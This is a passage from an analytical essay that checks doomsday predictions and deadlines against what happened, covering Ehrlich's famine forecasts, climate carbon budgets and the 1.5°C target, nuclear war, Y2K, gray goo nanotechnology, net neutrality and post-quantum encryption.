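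One of Paul and Anne Ehrlich's replies to their critics was that the book's stories about the future were scenarios, meant to illustrate what might happen. This is a fair defense of the chapter that contains those stories, but not of the opening page, where Paul stated flatly that the famines would come.

The Ehrlichs also argued that warnings like theirs had prompted people to act, which would make the book a self-defeating forecast. But Ehrlich had said that no crash program could prevent the famines, so a successful program would also have proved him wrong. Breeders had also done the most important work before the book was published, and their new wheat was already growing in Indian fields.

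The Ehrlichs could also point to deaths from hunger, which Paul Ehrlich estimated in 2009 at 200 to 300 million since 1968, or about 5 to 7 million a year. But in 1968 he had written that at least 3.5 million people would starve that year, and he had cited another estimate of 5 million deaths from malnutrition among Indian children alone. His later figure therefore fits terrible chronic hunger that continued, which is roughly what he had said the optimists expected, and not the enormous new famines of his opening page.

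His supporters' best argument is that the danger was only postponed. Norman Borlaug, who led the work on the new wheat, said in 1970 that it had given humanity a breathing space and could provide enough food for about three decades. A reader writing in Population Connection's *Letters to the Editor, September 2026* (2026) is gloomier, arguing that "technofixes" have merely prolonged the disaster and that other species are worse off. The reader has a point about other species, since more farmland and more people have left less room for wildlife. But by the time Borlaug's three decades ended, around 2000, population growth had slowed and yields were still rising.

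The postponement argument is also hard to test without a new date. In a 2014 essay for Project Syndicate, the Ehrlichs put humanity's chance of avoiding a collapse driven by starvation at 10%. A reader can't tell from that figure by what date the collapse should have happened.

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a tribute to him on 18 November, five days after von Foerster's doomsday. Bolt attacked the tribute in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall on 1 December, and Demsas also criticized it two days later.

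Demsas mainly objects to what the tribute leaves out. It calls Ehrlich a visionary but spends only one paragraph on his most influential book, and it puts "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She argues that a scientific journal should have discussed the failures seriously, along with his support for forced sterilization. She is right, because the predictions made him famous and the tribute says little about how they turned out. Her title goes too far, though, because Ehrlich did important work on how butterflies and plants evolve together, and his figure for population growth was close. Demsas also credits him with being specific, and without his dates there would be much less to check.

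### The deadline in reverse

Many governments now worry about too few births. China once punished couples for having a second child, but it has allowed three since 2021 and encourages people to have them. In Japan, Kishida's government called the years before 2030 the country's last chance to reverse the fall in births.

Extrapolating from low birth rates can easily produce another doomsday prediction. At Japan's 2024 rate of 1.15 births per woman, each generation is a little over half the size of the one before, and ten such generations would reduce a country of 123 million to about 350,000. Ehrlich similarly calculated that constant growth would produce 60 million billion people in 900 years, and he called the assumption of constant growth absurd.

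Stanley Henshaw, another letter writer in Population Connection, expects birth rates to recover on their own. He argues that people who want large families have more children and pass on some of that desire through genes and culture, so such people will be in the majority after a few generations. This could happen, but it depends on how strongly children take after their parents, and it would be far too slow to help Japan by 2030.

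The forecast behind the Japanese deadline is better than Ehrlich's because the number of potential mothers is largely known in advance. But most of the fall in births since the deadline was set came from women having fewer children, rather than from there being fewer women. Among Japanese nationals, births fell 11% between 2022 and 2024, from about 771,000 to 686,000, while births per woman fell about 9%, from 1.26 to 1.15. Von Foerster and Song were also wrong about births per woman, and the 2031 figure can't be predicted from the number of women already alive.

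## What happened to the deadlines on climate and the environment?

Climate campaigners have mostly set target deadlines, which can't be refuted by a date passing without disaster the way Ehrlich's forecast of famine was. Some people did predict dates for a climate catastrophe, though, and their predictions have been about as wrong as his.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 forecasts of a climate-caused apocalypse, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the forecast dates had passed without an apocalypse, and the other 31 were still in the future.

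Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, so people who read about the subject there will mostly see the confident ones. Rode and Fischbeck suspect that the media are biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Another possible explanation is that famous people, who would have drawn attention anyway, make bolder forecasts.

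The failure of all 48 forecasts shows that the forecasters were far too confident, but we can't tell from it whether the risk was small or zero. If civilization had ended, no researchers would have been left to record a successful forecast. Even if each forecast had a 1% chance of coming true, all 48 would fail about 62% of the time (0.99⁴⁸), and researchers would be around to count them only in those cases.

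This defense only covers forecasts of total collapse, because many people would survive a famine, a flooded coastline or an ice-free Arctic and could report it. In 2012 the Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams predicted that the Arctic would be free of sea ice in late summer by 2015 or 2016. Scientists call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometers of ice remain, and in September 2016 there were still more than 4 million. Wadhams had extrapolated a steep recent decline in ice volume, much as von Foerster had extrapolated population growth. In most climate models, the first ice-free summer comes decades later.

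Some expired dates were deadlines for action rather than forecasts of when the harm would occur. In 1989 the Associated Press reported a warning from Noel Brown, a UN environment official, that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if governments did not reverse global warming by 2000. Brown meant that governments had ten years to act and that the flooding would come later if they didn't, but skeptics often quote him as forecasting that the nations would be gone by 2000. Any count of expired forecasts depends on whether it includes cases like this.

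In January 1970 *Life* magazine told readers that city dwellers would need gas masks within a decade and that pollution would halve the sunlight reaching the Earth by 1985. Both forecasts failed. The first may have been partly self-defeating, because Congress passed the Clean Air Act that December. The second was wrong even though pollution kept growing in much of the world, since it dimmed the sunlight by only a few percent.

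### How a temperature becomes a date

The best-known climate deadlines come from a three-step calculation. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how each step entered climate policy.

Governments first choose a temperature. In 1992 they agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining "dangerous". From the mid-1990s they increasingly took this to mean limiting warming to less than 2°C above the pre-industrial level, and in 2015 the Paris Agreement added 1.5°C as a more ambitious goal.

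Scientists then convert the temperature into a carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO₂) that people can still emit before warming reaches the limit. They can do this because peak warming rises almost in proportion to all the CO₂ that people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, estimates that each 1,000 billion tons adds about 0.45°C. In simplified form:

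budget = (limit − warming so far − further warming from other gases) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 billion tons

The last step is to divide the budget by a year's emissions, which gives the number of years left.

According to PBS, some scientists put warming so far at 1.4°C, averaged over twenty years, which leaves 0.1°C before the 1.5°C limit. If other gases will add 0.04°C, that leaves 0.06°C for carbon dioxide. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tons, the remaining budget is about 133 billion tons. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has a similar estimate of 130 billion tons for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, or roughly three years of current emissions, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years*.

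"Three years left" means that three years of unchanged emissions would use up the budget. Governments that waited until then to start cutting would have to stop all emissions at once, but starting now could make the budget last longer. Health Policy Watch reports that UNEP found only one path that stays within the budget, in which CO₂ emissions fall steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031. Over those six years, emissions would average half the present rate of about 42 billion tons a year, for a total of 126 billion tons. UNEP therefore seems to have counted its budget from 2025, and by the time it published the figure in September 2026, people had already used up about half of it.

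The deadline can also move a long way even if emissions don't change. If warming so far were 1.35°C instead of 1.4°C, the budget in the example would rise from 133 to 244 billion tons, and the deadline would move back by more than two and a half years. An error of 0.05°C can nearly double a budget that is almost gone, though it hardly matters while the limit is far away.

McSweeney and Pearce (2017), in *Just four years left of the 1.5C carbon budget*, used the IPCC's older figures and found that four years and one month of the budget remained. The next year the IPCC more than doubled the budget, because researchers had begun to calculate it from measured warming and the older models had slightly overestimated the warming from the CO₂ emitted so far. The website Carbon Brief, which had published the 2017 analysis, added a note that newer work had superseded it.

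| Estimate | Chance of staying below 1.5°C | CO₂ left (billion tons) | Budget runs out at constant emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| McSweeney and Pearce, 2017 | 66% | about 163 | early 2021 |
| IPCC, 2018 | 66% | 420 | about 2028 |
| IPCC, 2018 | 50% | 580 | late 2031 |
| UNEP, 2026 | 50% | about 130 | early 2028 |

The two IPCC rows come from the same report. Accepting a 50% chance of success instead of 66% extends the deadline by nearly four years, so a deadline is incomplete unless it includes the odds.

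Allowing overshoot moves the deadline back further. Asayama and colleagues explain that a carbon budget can be defined to run out when the temperature first passes the limit, or to let the temperature pass the limit and come back down later. The second definition permits more emissions now, on condition that people later remove CO₂ from the air. How far the deadline moves depends on how much later removal people are willing to count on.

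### The countdown from 2008 to 2026

On 1 August 2008 Andrew Simms and the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, announced that the world had 100 months to avoid a climate disaster and launched a ticking clock. When the clock stopped on 1 December 2016, the geographer Mike Hulme marked the occasion with an essay, *Deadline-ism* (Hulme, 2016). It quotes the original claim that the world "could reach a tipping point for the beginnings of runaway climate change" by that date.

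The calculation behind the clock was more modest. It estimated when greenhouse gases would reach a level at which warming was no longer "likely" to stay below 2°C. The IPCC defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66%, so the clock was counting down to when the chance would slip from just above 66% to just below it. The 100 months failed as a deadline for that target, as well as a forecast of disaster. In October 2026, almost ten years after the clock stopped, UNEP still had a scenario with a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C, although it requires steep emissions cuts that governments have not promised.

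UNEP's own deadlines concerned 1.5°C as well as 2°C. Since 2010 it has published a yearly report on the emissions gap, the difference between the emissions that governments' plans would produce and the emissions a temperature target allows. *Only three years to save 1.5C climate target, says UNEP* (Evans, 2016) covers the first seven reports, whose warnings grew stronger over time. UNEP warned in 2011 that the window was "rapidly narrowing", in 2013 that many ways of meeting 1.5°C would be lost in 2020, and in 2016 that stronger action before 2020 was "likely the last chance" for 1.5°C, though Evans's headline omits the word "likely".

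The benchmarks also changed. In 2013 UNEP set the most the world could emit in 2030 and still probably stay below 2°C at 35 billion tons of greenhouse gases. In 2014 it raised the figure to 42 billion. The older scenarios had assumed that serious cuts would start in 2010, but those cuts didn't happen. The new scenarios started cuts later and kept to the same temperature by assuming that people would remove much more CO₂ from the air later in the century.

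In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris Agreement for the UN, and five co-authors published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in *Nature*. They wrote that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions didn't begin to fall by 2020, and they listed what the world had to achieve by then. Jesse Reynolds checked the list in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020). Emissions were falling, but only because of the pandemic. He found that the world had met none of the specific targets and was not on track for any. Electric cars, for example, made up 2.6% of new car sales in 2019, against a target of 15%.

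The cars passed 15% in 2023, and renewable sources reached their target of 30% of electricity in the same year. Both were about three years late but still cut emissions. Missing a target deadline usually means that the benefits come later.

The most famous deadline came from an IPCC report in October 2018, which estimated that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. That was 12 to 34 years away. Asayama and colleagues trace the "12 years" slogan to the early end of this range, and news headlines presented it as the time left to avoid catastrophe. The IPCC had also calculated that CO₂ emissions needed to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030, so almost half the work should be finished by then. Neither figure made 2030 a sudden threshold for catastrophe or the year to start cutting emissions.

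However, 12 years was a good estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C. In May 2026 the World Meteorological Organization put the chance that average warming over 2026–2030 will exceed 1.5°C at 75%, according to the Climate Centre. Journalists who ignored most of the IPCC's range gave a more accurate date than its midpoint, 2041, though they were wrong to call that date a catastrophe.

### "Now or never"

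In April 2022 Jim Skea, a co-chair of the IPCC's work on cutting emissions, told reporters, "It's now or never, if we want to limit global warming to 1.5". Inside Climate News' *One Last Climate Warning in New IPCC Report* explains that he meant the goal would be impossible without immediate and deep emissions cuts in every sector. This is a now-or-never claim in the strict sense, and unlike many people who make such claims, Skea specified exactly what would be lost.

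The IPCC's written summary was less clear. It stated that emissions peaked between 2020 and "at the latest" 2025 in the scenarios that limited warming to 1.5°C. Most of the media concluded that emissions could grow for another three years. Several of the scientists explain why this was wrong in The ASEAN Post's *Climate Change*. Their models work in five-year steps, so 2025 is the next entry after 2020. In every scenario that meets 1.5°C, emissions are already lower by 2025. Most of the scenarios had the peak in 2020, but the pandemic delayed the report by about a year.

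The scientists could have written that emissions should already have peaked. But governments have to approve the summary line by line, and Edward Byers, who helped write it, recalls long discussions about whether it could include words such as "now" or "immediately". Some people worried that the words would soon be out of date. Byers thought "immediately" would have been best. The 2025 deadline came partly from the way the models divide up time and partly from diplomatic compromise, and it made the task look easier than it was.

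Emissions did not clearly peak by 2025 either. They came to 58.4 billion tons that year, a little less than in 2024, but the difference was too small for UNEP to be sure they had fallen.

### The window closes

In October 2026 UNEP declared that the original goal could no longer be met. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) quotes UNEP's finding that passing 1.5°C is now "imminent and unavoidable". Until then UNEP had measured plans against scenarios with "no or limited overshoot", in which warming temporarily exceeds 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C. In the best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has a roughly even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

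Al-Monitor (2026) reported in September that UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, had told journalists that 1.5°C was still the goal but that the world now had to approach it "from above". A month later, in Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026), she called a return to 1.5°C by the end of the century "possible".

It would require people to remove roughly 320 billion tons of CO₂ this century, according to UNEP's executive summary, which the blog Desdemona Despair reprints in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) compares this to about eight years of the world's CO₂ emissions. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, it comes to a little over 4 billion tons a year, and UNEP is unsure whether anyone can remove that much.

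The summary also sets the next deadline, with UNEP warning that the new scenarios "will also slip away" without stringent cuts starting from 2025. UNEP published this in October 2026, when the starting date had already passed and emissions were roughly flat, a problem the 2022 scenarios also had.

UN officials were slow to admit that the first window had closed. In March 2023 the IPCC considered it more likely than not that warming would reach 1.5°C even if emissions fell very quickly. Legal Planet's *The IPCC Should Just Say 1.5 C is Dead* (2023) argued that the IPCC should have stated the conclusion outright. Joeri Rogelj, an IPCC author, defended the target as feasible in June 2024 but also conceded that the window had "all but closed" (Rogelj, 2024). In November 2025 the lead author of UNEP's report told reporters that the world could no longer totally avoid passing 1.5°C, according to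 Dawn. That same month Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, still described the goal as potentially "within reach", according to Scientific American.

Stiell may have meant that the world could get back to 1.5°C by 2100. If so, "within reach" had changed meaning, and few listeners would have noticed.

Skeptics usually accuse advocates of setting deadlines too early, but here the advocates kept one open too long. Either way, the public always hears that there is a little time left, never that there is plenty or none. One likely reason for keeping the deadline open is fear of discouraging people. When UNEP published a separate report on overshoot in September 2026, the research group Climate Analytics warned of this risk in the title of its response, *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026). Another likely reason is the need for government approval. Peter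 Thorne, a climate scientist at Maynooth University, said in The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026) that the science in the September report was not radically new. UNEP could express it in a more "unfiltered" way because governments had not gone through that report line by line.

### The case against deadline-ism

Hulme mainly objects that the deadlines imply sudden thresholds that don't exist. The climate did not change abruptly on 1 December 2016 and will not on the day warming reaches 1.5°C. The damage grows with each fraction of a degree. Supporters of the 1.5°C target agree, and a defense of it in Salon (2022) called temperature goals "always arbitrary" and noted that 1.6°C is better than 1.7°C.

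Hulme claims more than this supports. He writes that the climate "certainly" passed no tipping point that week, but he shouldn't be certain if, as he then writes, people can't know when or where such points are reached. In 2025 Tim Lenton and colleagues concluded that warm-water coral reefs had probably passed their tipping point, at about 1.2°C of warming. Hulme also writes that it is never too late to make purposeful interventions. That is true of warming in general, but not of a dead reef or the goal of never exceeding 1.5°C.

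He also objects to deadlines on moral grounds, because they base the reason to act on a prediction about a particular date, when people could act out of care or duty, which don't expire. But a government can't use a sense of duty to decide whether to close a coal plant this year or in ten years, so it needs some kind of schedule.

Asayama and colleagues, who include Hulme, worry more about politics. They argue that a deadline invites governments to declare an emergency, and that others can then use the "stolen rhetoric" of emergency to justify authoritarian rule or solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). They also think a countdown makes people judge policies only by whether they meet a numerical target, and neglect whether they are fair. The first fear has not come true in Britain. Parliament declared a climate emergency there in May 2019, but the declaration had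 no legal force, and the main law that followed was an ordinary one. The second fear is harder to dismiss, because a slogan about years left doesn't address who should pay.

Their third concern is credibility, because they expect the public to become cynical about climate science itself when the disaster doesn't arrive on time. Reynolds adds that supporters may despair and that opponents use missed deadlines in their attacks. Opponents certainly do quote them. But neither Reynolds nor Asayama and colleagues measured how much the missed deadlines have reduced trust, and finding out would take experiments on alarming messages.

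Asayama and colleagues were most accurate about deadlines being extended. They predicted in 2019 that politicians under pressure from a deadline might move it instead of meeting it, and that allowing overshoot would help them avoid appearing to fail. UNEP's 2026 report shows how this can work. The gap in 2035 between governments' fullest pledges and the 1.5°C target would have been 25 billion tons under the older scenario, in which cuts began in 2020. It is 16 billion under the new one, so UNEP's change of scenario removed more than a third of the gap.

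UNEP explained the change openly, though, and it would have been worse to keep measuring plans against a path nobody could follow. Readers can still see the effect of delay by comparing the two paths. To follow the old path from 2019, the world needed to cut emissions by 5.0% a year until 2030. The new path requires cuts of 5.7% a year until 2035, and even then warming peaks 0.2 or 0.3°C above the limit.

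### The case for the deadlines

Advocates can reply that most of the official warnings were conditional and have held up. In 2016 UNEP wrote that the 1.5°C goal would probably be lost without stronger action before 2020. Governments did too little, and the goal was lost. Skea's 2022 warning had the same form and the same outcome. Critics who count these two warnings as failed predictions of doom have misread them.

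However, these claims were fairly easy to get right. A fixed budget must run out if emissions stay high, and it took little foresight in 2016 to doubt that governments would act quickly enough. The outcome also doesn't show that 2020 was the last chance. Nobody made deep cuts in 2021 either, so we can't observe whether cuts then would have been too late. The larger budget estimated in 2018 suggests there was slightly more time than UNEP had thought.

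Advocates also argue that deadlines prompted people to act. Even Asayama and colleagues credit the "12 years" headlines with helping to start the school strikes, and they link the headlines to the proposal for a Green New Deal in the United States. Salon defended the 1.5°C goal, arguing that it had pushed countries to strengthen their plans and made policies such as phasing out natural gas seem possible.

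Britain is a useful case because the dates are clear. In June 2019, eight months after the IPCC's report, parliament made it law to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Within days of the report, before the strikes and the emergency declaration, ministers had asked their climate advisers to look into such a target. So the IPCC's findings mattered, but the slogan's effect is harder to judge.

Global greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Campaigns with deadlines may deserve some of the credit. But German subsidies and Chinese factories were making solar panels cheaper long before the 1.5°C countdown began, and we can't observe what would have happened over the decade without the campaigns.

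### How accurate were the scientists?

The campaign dates are a poor guide to the quality of the science behind them, which researchers can test separately. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues published *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, which compared 17 projections of global temperature made between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures later recorded. Ten were consistent with the observations.

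A projection of this kind combines a guess about how much greenhouse gas people will emit with a calculation of how much warming the gas will cause. Only the calculation is climate physics. To test the calculation alone, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming in each projection by the extra heat that its assumed gases would trap, and did the same for the real world. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

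The best-known miss came from James Hansen of NASA. In 1988, the middle one of his three scenarios projected warming about 50% faster than what occurred, mainly because he assumed too much methane and too many ozone-damaging chemicals, which governments soon restricted. With the actual amounts, his model would have come close to the observed warming.

These results apply to the planet's average temperature, so they don't support forecasts of famine, war or the collapse of civilization, which also depend on how people cope with the heat. But they show that climate scientists had a much better record than the makers of countdown clocks.

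## What happened to the deadlines on technology?

Deadlines on technology have had more varied outcomes than those on population and climate. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow predicted that nuclear bombs would start going off within ten years, but nobody has used one in war since 1945. Programmers fixed the year 2000 bug before its date. Nobody has built the self-replicating machines that two technologists warned about. The repeal of American net neutrality rules did far less harm than campaigners predicted, and the deadline for replacing today's encryption is still ahead.

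### Nuclear war

Snow, who had trained as a physicist, told American scientists in December 1960 that if governments agreed to restrict nuclear arms, they would run some risk that another country would cheat. If they didn't agree, he said, China and several other countries would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called this a certainty on statistical grounds, because if enough countries made enough bombs, accident, folly or madness would eventually set one off.

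He was right about China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, but no other country tested its first until India in 1974. American bombers carrying nuclear bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. The ordinary explosives in some of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Governments partly did what Snow asked. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. These agreements probably helped limit the number of nuclear countries, so his warning may have helped prevent some of what it predicted. But the world's stockpile still grew from about 20,000 warheads in 1960 to about 70,000 in 1986, and the arms race he feared went on without the disaster he predicted.

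His worst mistake was the word "certainty". Even if the chance of a bomb going off had been a terrifying 10% every year, the world would have had a 35% chance of getting through the decade without one (0.9¹⁰).

The Doomsday Clock gives no date for catastrophe. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists founded the magazine in 1945, and it created the clock two years later, with midnight standing for apocalypse. On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin moved the hands forward four seconds to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). At the end of the Cold War, they stood at 17 minutes to midnight.

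We can't score the Doomsday Clock as a forecast, because a minute on it doesn't correspond to any probability. It now covers climate change, AI and disinformation as well as nuclear war. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war. The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) notes that the group that sets the clock has switched from counting minutes to counting seconds in the past few years. The clock is now so close to midnight that it can only show further decline in very small steps.

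Skeptics can fairly point out that the war hasn't happened. That counts against the most alarming estimates but is compatible with a considerable risk. The table covers the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first test, in 1949, and assumes the same risk every year.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of no war in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

The long peace nearly rules out a steady risk of 10% a year and makes 3% look unlikely, but it hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 1%. Over the next century, though, a yearly risk of 1% means a 63% chance of war, while a risk of 0.1% means about 10%.

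Near misses help a little with the estimate. In October 1962, by several accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American ships considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. In 1979 a training exercise got into the American warning computers and looked like a Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches. If each incident had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war, which is a guess, the chance of surviving all three was 73%, so our survival doesn't show that they were harmless. Someone caught the error each time, and it's hard to know how much of that was luck.

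### The year 2000 bug

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had a date that nobody could dispute. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 and get 34. A year later, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65.

The damage from the Year 2000 problem was much harder to predict than its date. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, said he didn't know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or set off a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

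*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that Americans spent an estimated $100 billion on Y2K repairs. Estimates of worldwide spending ran from $320 billion to $500 billion. Very little went wrong afterward. Some Medicare payments were late, a spy satellite system worked less well than usual, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage.

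The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary. But it had held 35 hearings to spur people into action, so it was judging its own campaign. A better test is what happened to the countries and firms that did little.

In September 1999 the committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing nations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Most analysts agreed that Italy and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, yet neither suffered serious disruption. The committee was surprised and offered several explanations. Late starters had learned from the early ones and made repairs quickly in the last two months, and multinational companies had fixed their own plants abroad. Some organizations switched to manual operation for the night, and many set their computers' clocks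 back, which postponed the problem.

If these explanations are right, some work was needed but much of it could have been cheaper. Other countries also had more trouble than they admitted. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported some. Bennett told the Senate that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. They could have hidden a small problem such as a billing error, but a national blackout would have been almost impossible to hide.

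Small firms had also paid the problem little attention, as the committee complained in early 1999 in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. By one estimate, 1.5 million small firms in the United States did nothing about it. On the first working day of 2000, the government's Small Business Administration received roughly 40 calls about computer trouble, none of it critical.

A bank couldn't safely have copied the small firms that did little to prepare. A shop can correct a wrong invoice by hand, and many small firms used software that the supplier had already repaired at other people's expense. Some unrepaired faults did cause harm. In northern England, a hospital program began to miscalculate mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

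The fears about embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, were badly exaggerated. Projections from late 1998 and early 1999 put their failure rate at 2 to 3%, but tests in the last months of 1999 lowered it to 0.001%. A factory with 10,000 such chips would have 200 to 300 failures at the projected rate, but about a 90% chance of none at the revised rate.

Most of the work on large, old systems was therefore probably needed, but much of the work on chips probably wasn't. Organizations would have spent some of the $100 billion later anyway, since they often replaced old computers sooner than planned instead of repairing them.

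### Self-replicating nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He calculated that if a machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours (36 doublings). In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, if they hadn't run out of chemicals long before. He warned that replicators able to feed on the living world could spread too fast for anyone to stop them, a danger people came to call "gray goo".

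Drexler gave no firm date. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. He also worried about genetic engineering and robotics. He thought small groups, or even individuals, would be able to misuse all three technologies, whereas a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large organization.

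Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose ideas had first alarmed Joy, argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technology was inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Governments did not give up any of the research. The United States began a national nanotechnology program the year Joy's essay appeared and has put billions of dollars into it, though mostly for new materials and chemistry rather than assemblers.

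Many experts came to doubt that gray goo was a realistic danger. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers couldn't work, because their "fingers" would be too fat to place single atoms and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that living cells already build complicated molecules without any fingers. His argument was the stronger one on whether molecular machines are possible, but a cell is very far from a machine that can build anything. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that self-replicating nanomachines would be possible in the foreseeable future, and told regulators to look at more immediate hazards, such as tiny particles that might be toxic.

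Drexler himself changed his emphasis that year. He and Chris Phoenix argued that a manufacturer would have no use for a machine that could survive and multiply in the open, since a fixed factory would be simpler and more efficient. They concluded that an accident was unlikely because someone would have to build gray goo deliberately.

Joy's twenty years ended in 2020, and nobody has built an assembler, mainly because the engineering was so difficult. The warning may also have had some effect, since Drexler has complained that the gray goo scare turned funders against his kind of research.

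The concern about genetic engineering has held up better. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. These bacteria might evade the defenses of people, animals and plants. Bacteria already copy themselves, so this danger doesn't depend on inventing an assembler. The scientists thought such bacteria were at least ten years away.

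### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some sites or charging others for faster delivery. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015 and voted to repeal them on 14 December 2017.

Senator Bernie Sanders called the vote "the end of the internet as we know it". Senate Democrats warned on Twitter that people would get the internet one word at a time, and campaigners expected providers to sell access to websites in packages, like cable television channels. The critics could explain how such harm might happen, since many American homes have only one or two providers to choose from, and some of those providers own video services that compete with Netflix.

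The repeal took effect in June 2018. The packages never came, providers didn't start blocking lawful websites, and typical connection speeds more than doubled within five years. Some milder predictions were more accurate. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst found in 2019 that mobile carriers were slowing video even when their networks weren't busy, though some carriers had begun before the repeal. AT&T didn't count its own HBO Max against its mobile customers' data allowances, but it did count Netflix.

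AT&T stopped in 2021 because of a net neutrality law in California. Several states had passed such laws in response to the repeal, and companies knew that the FCC might bring its rules back. So the country never fully went without net neutrality rules, and campaigners can argue that their alarm helped prevent the worst.

But they could have checked their prediction against 2014, when a court had struck down most of an earlier set of rules and the FCC had not yet replaced them. That year, Netflix ran slowly for many Comcast customers until it agreed to pay Comcast for a better connection. This was a real problem, but much smaller than the end of the internet.

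Supporters of the repeal made poor predictions too. Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, expected the repeal to increase investment in broadband. Investment rose in 2018 and was then roughly flat, according to the industry's own figures.

The FCC restored the federal rules in April 2024, so the vote wasn't the last chance to have them. An appeals court struck them down again in January 2025, relying on a Supreme Court decision that had made judges less deferential to federal agencies. Restoring them now would probably take an act of Congress. The opportunity may have closed, but if so, it was because of a court decision that hardly anyone was talking about in 2017.

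### Encryption and quantum computers

Much of the encryption that protects websites, payments and private messages depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a computer. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, published replacements designed to resist quantum computers, known as post-quantum standards.

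The official dates for switching to quantum-resistant encryption have moved earlier. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) contains the draft of NIST's original timetable. President Trump then signed an executive order on 22 June 2026, and its dates are listed in Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*. The other dates come from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

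| Set by | Date | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 1 January 2027 | New equipment for national security systems must resist quantum computers |
| Google | 2029 | Google finishes its own switch |
| Executive order | end of 2030 | The most important federal systems switch the way they agree on secret keys |
| Executive order | end of 2031 | The same systems switch their digital signatures |
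| NIST draft | after 2035 | NIST no longer allows the old methods |

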